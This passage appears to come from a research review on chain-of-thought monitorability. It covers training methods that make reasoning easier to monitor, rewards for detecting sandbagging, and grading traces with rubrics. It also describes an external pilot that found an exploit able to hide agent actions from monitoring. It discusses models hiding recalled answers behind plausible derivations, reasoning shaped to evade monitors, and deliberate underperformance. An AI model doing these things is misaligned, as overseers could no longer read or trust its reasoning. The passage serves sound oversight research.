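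Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide evidence that training can improve monitoring by rewarding traces for mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the trace reduces uncertainty about that output. The method needs neither labels nor a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one trained against a monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict.

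However, an informative trace need not be sound. "I cancel the sixes, so the answer is 1/4" shows exactly what the policy did, but the method is invalid. A trace can also be sound but uninformative, as when a policy recalls an answer and then writes a valid derivation to fit it. A miracle step is a flaw in a proof, but it is also a clue that the answer came from somewhere else. A rubric that penalises miracle steps rewards a policy equally for deriving the answer and for hiding the recall behind a plausible argument.

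Training on any detailed rubric also rewards a model for writing its trace to match a specification. This could increase the kind of control over reasoning that OpenAI measured in Astra, even if every criterion were about mathematics.

Another approach is to reward the policy when a monitor reads its reasoning correctly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives a reward of 4 when the monitor correctly detects a target behaviour, −2 when it misses the behaviour or raises a false alarm, and 0 when it correctly reports none. For sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the target is a valid answer that differs from the correct one. The policy therefore earns more for a wrong answer revealed by its reasoning than for a right answer that the monitor correctly predicts. The paper warns that this method doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps its general accuracy.

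No published study appears to have measured monitorability before and after training on criteria for mathematical soundness. OpenAI has tracked monitorability during ordinary reinforcement learning, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies how it changes when the reward depends on checkable answers. The experiments with rubrics measured accuracy and sometimes the validity of the steps, but not whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour.

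The missing experiment is feasible, since OpenAI released datasets and code from its evaluations in April 2026. Researchers could train one copy of a policy on final answers alone and another on final answers plus a soundness rubric, then include a leaked answer in some of the test prompts. If the rubric helps, a monitor reading the traces should be better at detecting when the second policy used the leaked answer. Better proofs alone would not show that the rubric had made the reasoning easier to monitor.

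### Grading traces without training on them

A developer can also score traces with a rubric without using the scores in the reward. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* supplies a prompt that any capable model can use to score two qualities. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A trace that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes can score well on both, because neither quality requires the reasoning to be valid. Both scores are proxies, and a fluent trace could score high even if the model had reached its answer another way.

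This use avoids the main objection because no training update depends on the scores. The same is true of Verified Pass@N when a judge checks the reasoning of a finished policy. A developer could therefore use a soundness rubric to check whether reasoning has worsened during training on final answers, without rewarding the policy for pleasing the grader.

Scores can still put some pressure on a model if the developer changes the training recipe until they improve, or releases whichever version scores best. Redwood Research warns that pressure on qualities meant only for evaluation can make the evaluations misleading. This pressure is much weaker than that of a reward, though. Choosing one of eight checkpoints uses at most three bits of information from the scores, while reinforcement learning uses rewards at every update.

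### What developers' own reports can establish

A published rule records what a developer says it intends to do, but some training environments may break the rule, as the accidental grading showed. An admission of a mistake is stronger evidence because it damages the company making it, but the company still chooses which measurements to publish. Outsiders can't calculate how much pressure the accidental grading applied without knowing the size of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research found OpenAI's conclusion reasonable for readers who trust the company, but not convincing for anyone who assumes that it selects its evidence.

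Outsiders can't check the traces themselves either. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says users normally see summaries of the reasoning, and the company protects the raw text because competitors could train on it. In one of its tests, attackers recovered protected reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The protection has a legitimate purpose, but it also makes the traces harder to study independently.

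Giving outside evaluators access inside the company can fill part of the gap. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot in which two safety nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers had access to code, documentation and some staff, and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A similar visit could test the rule on grading by sampling what the graders receive and altering traces to see whether the rewards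 change.
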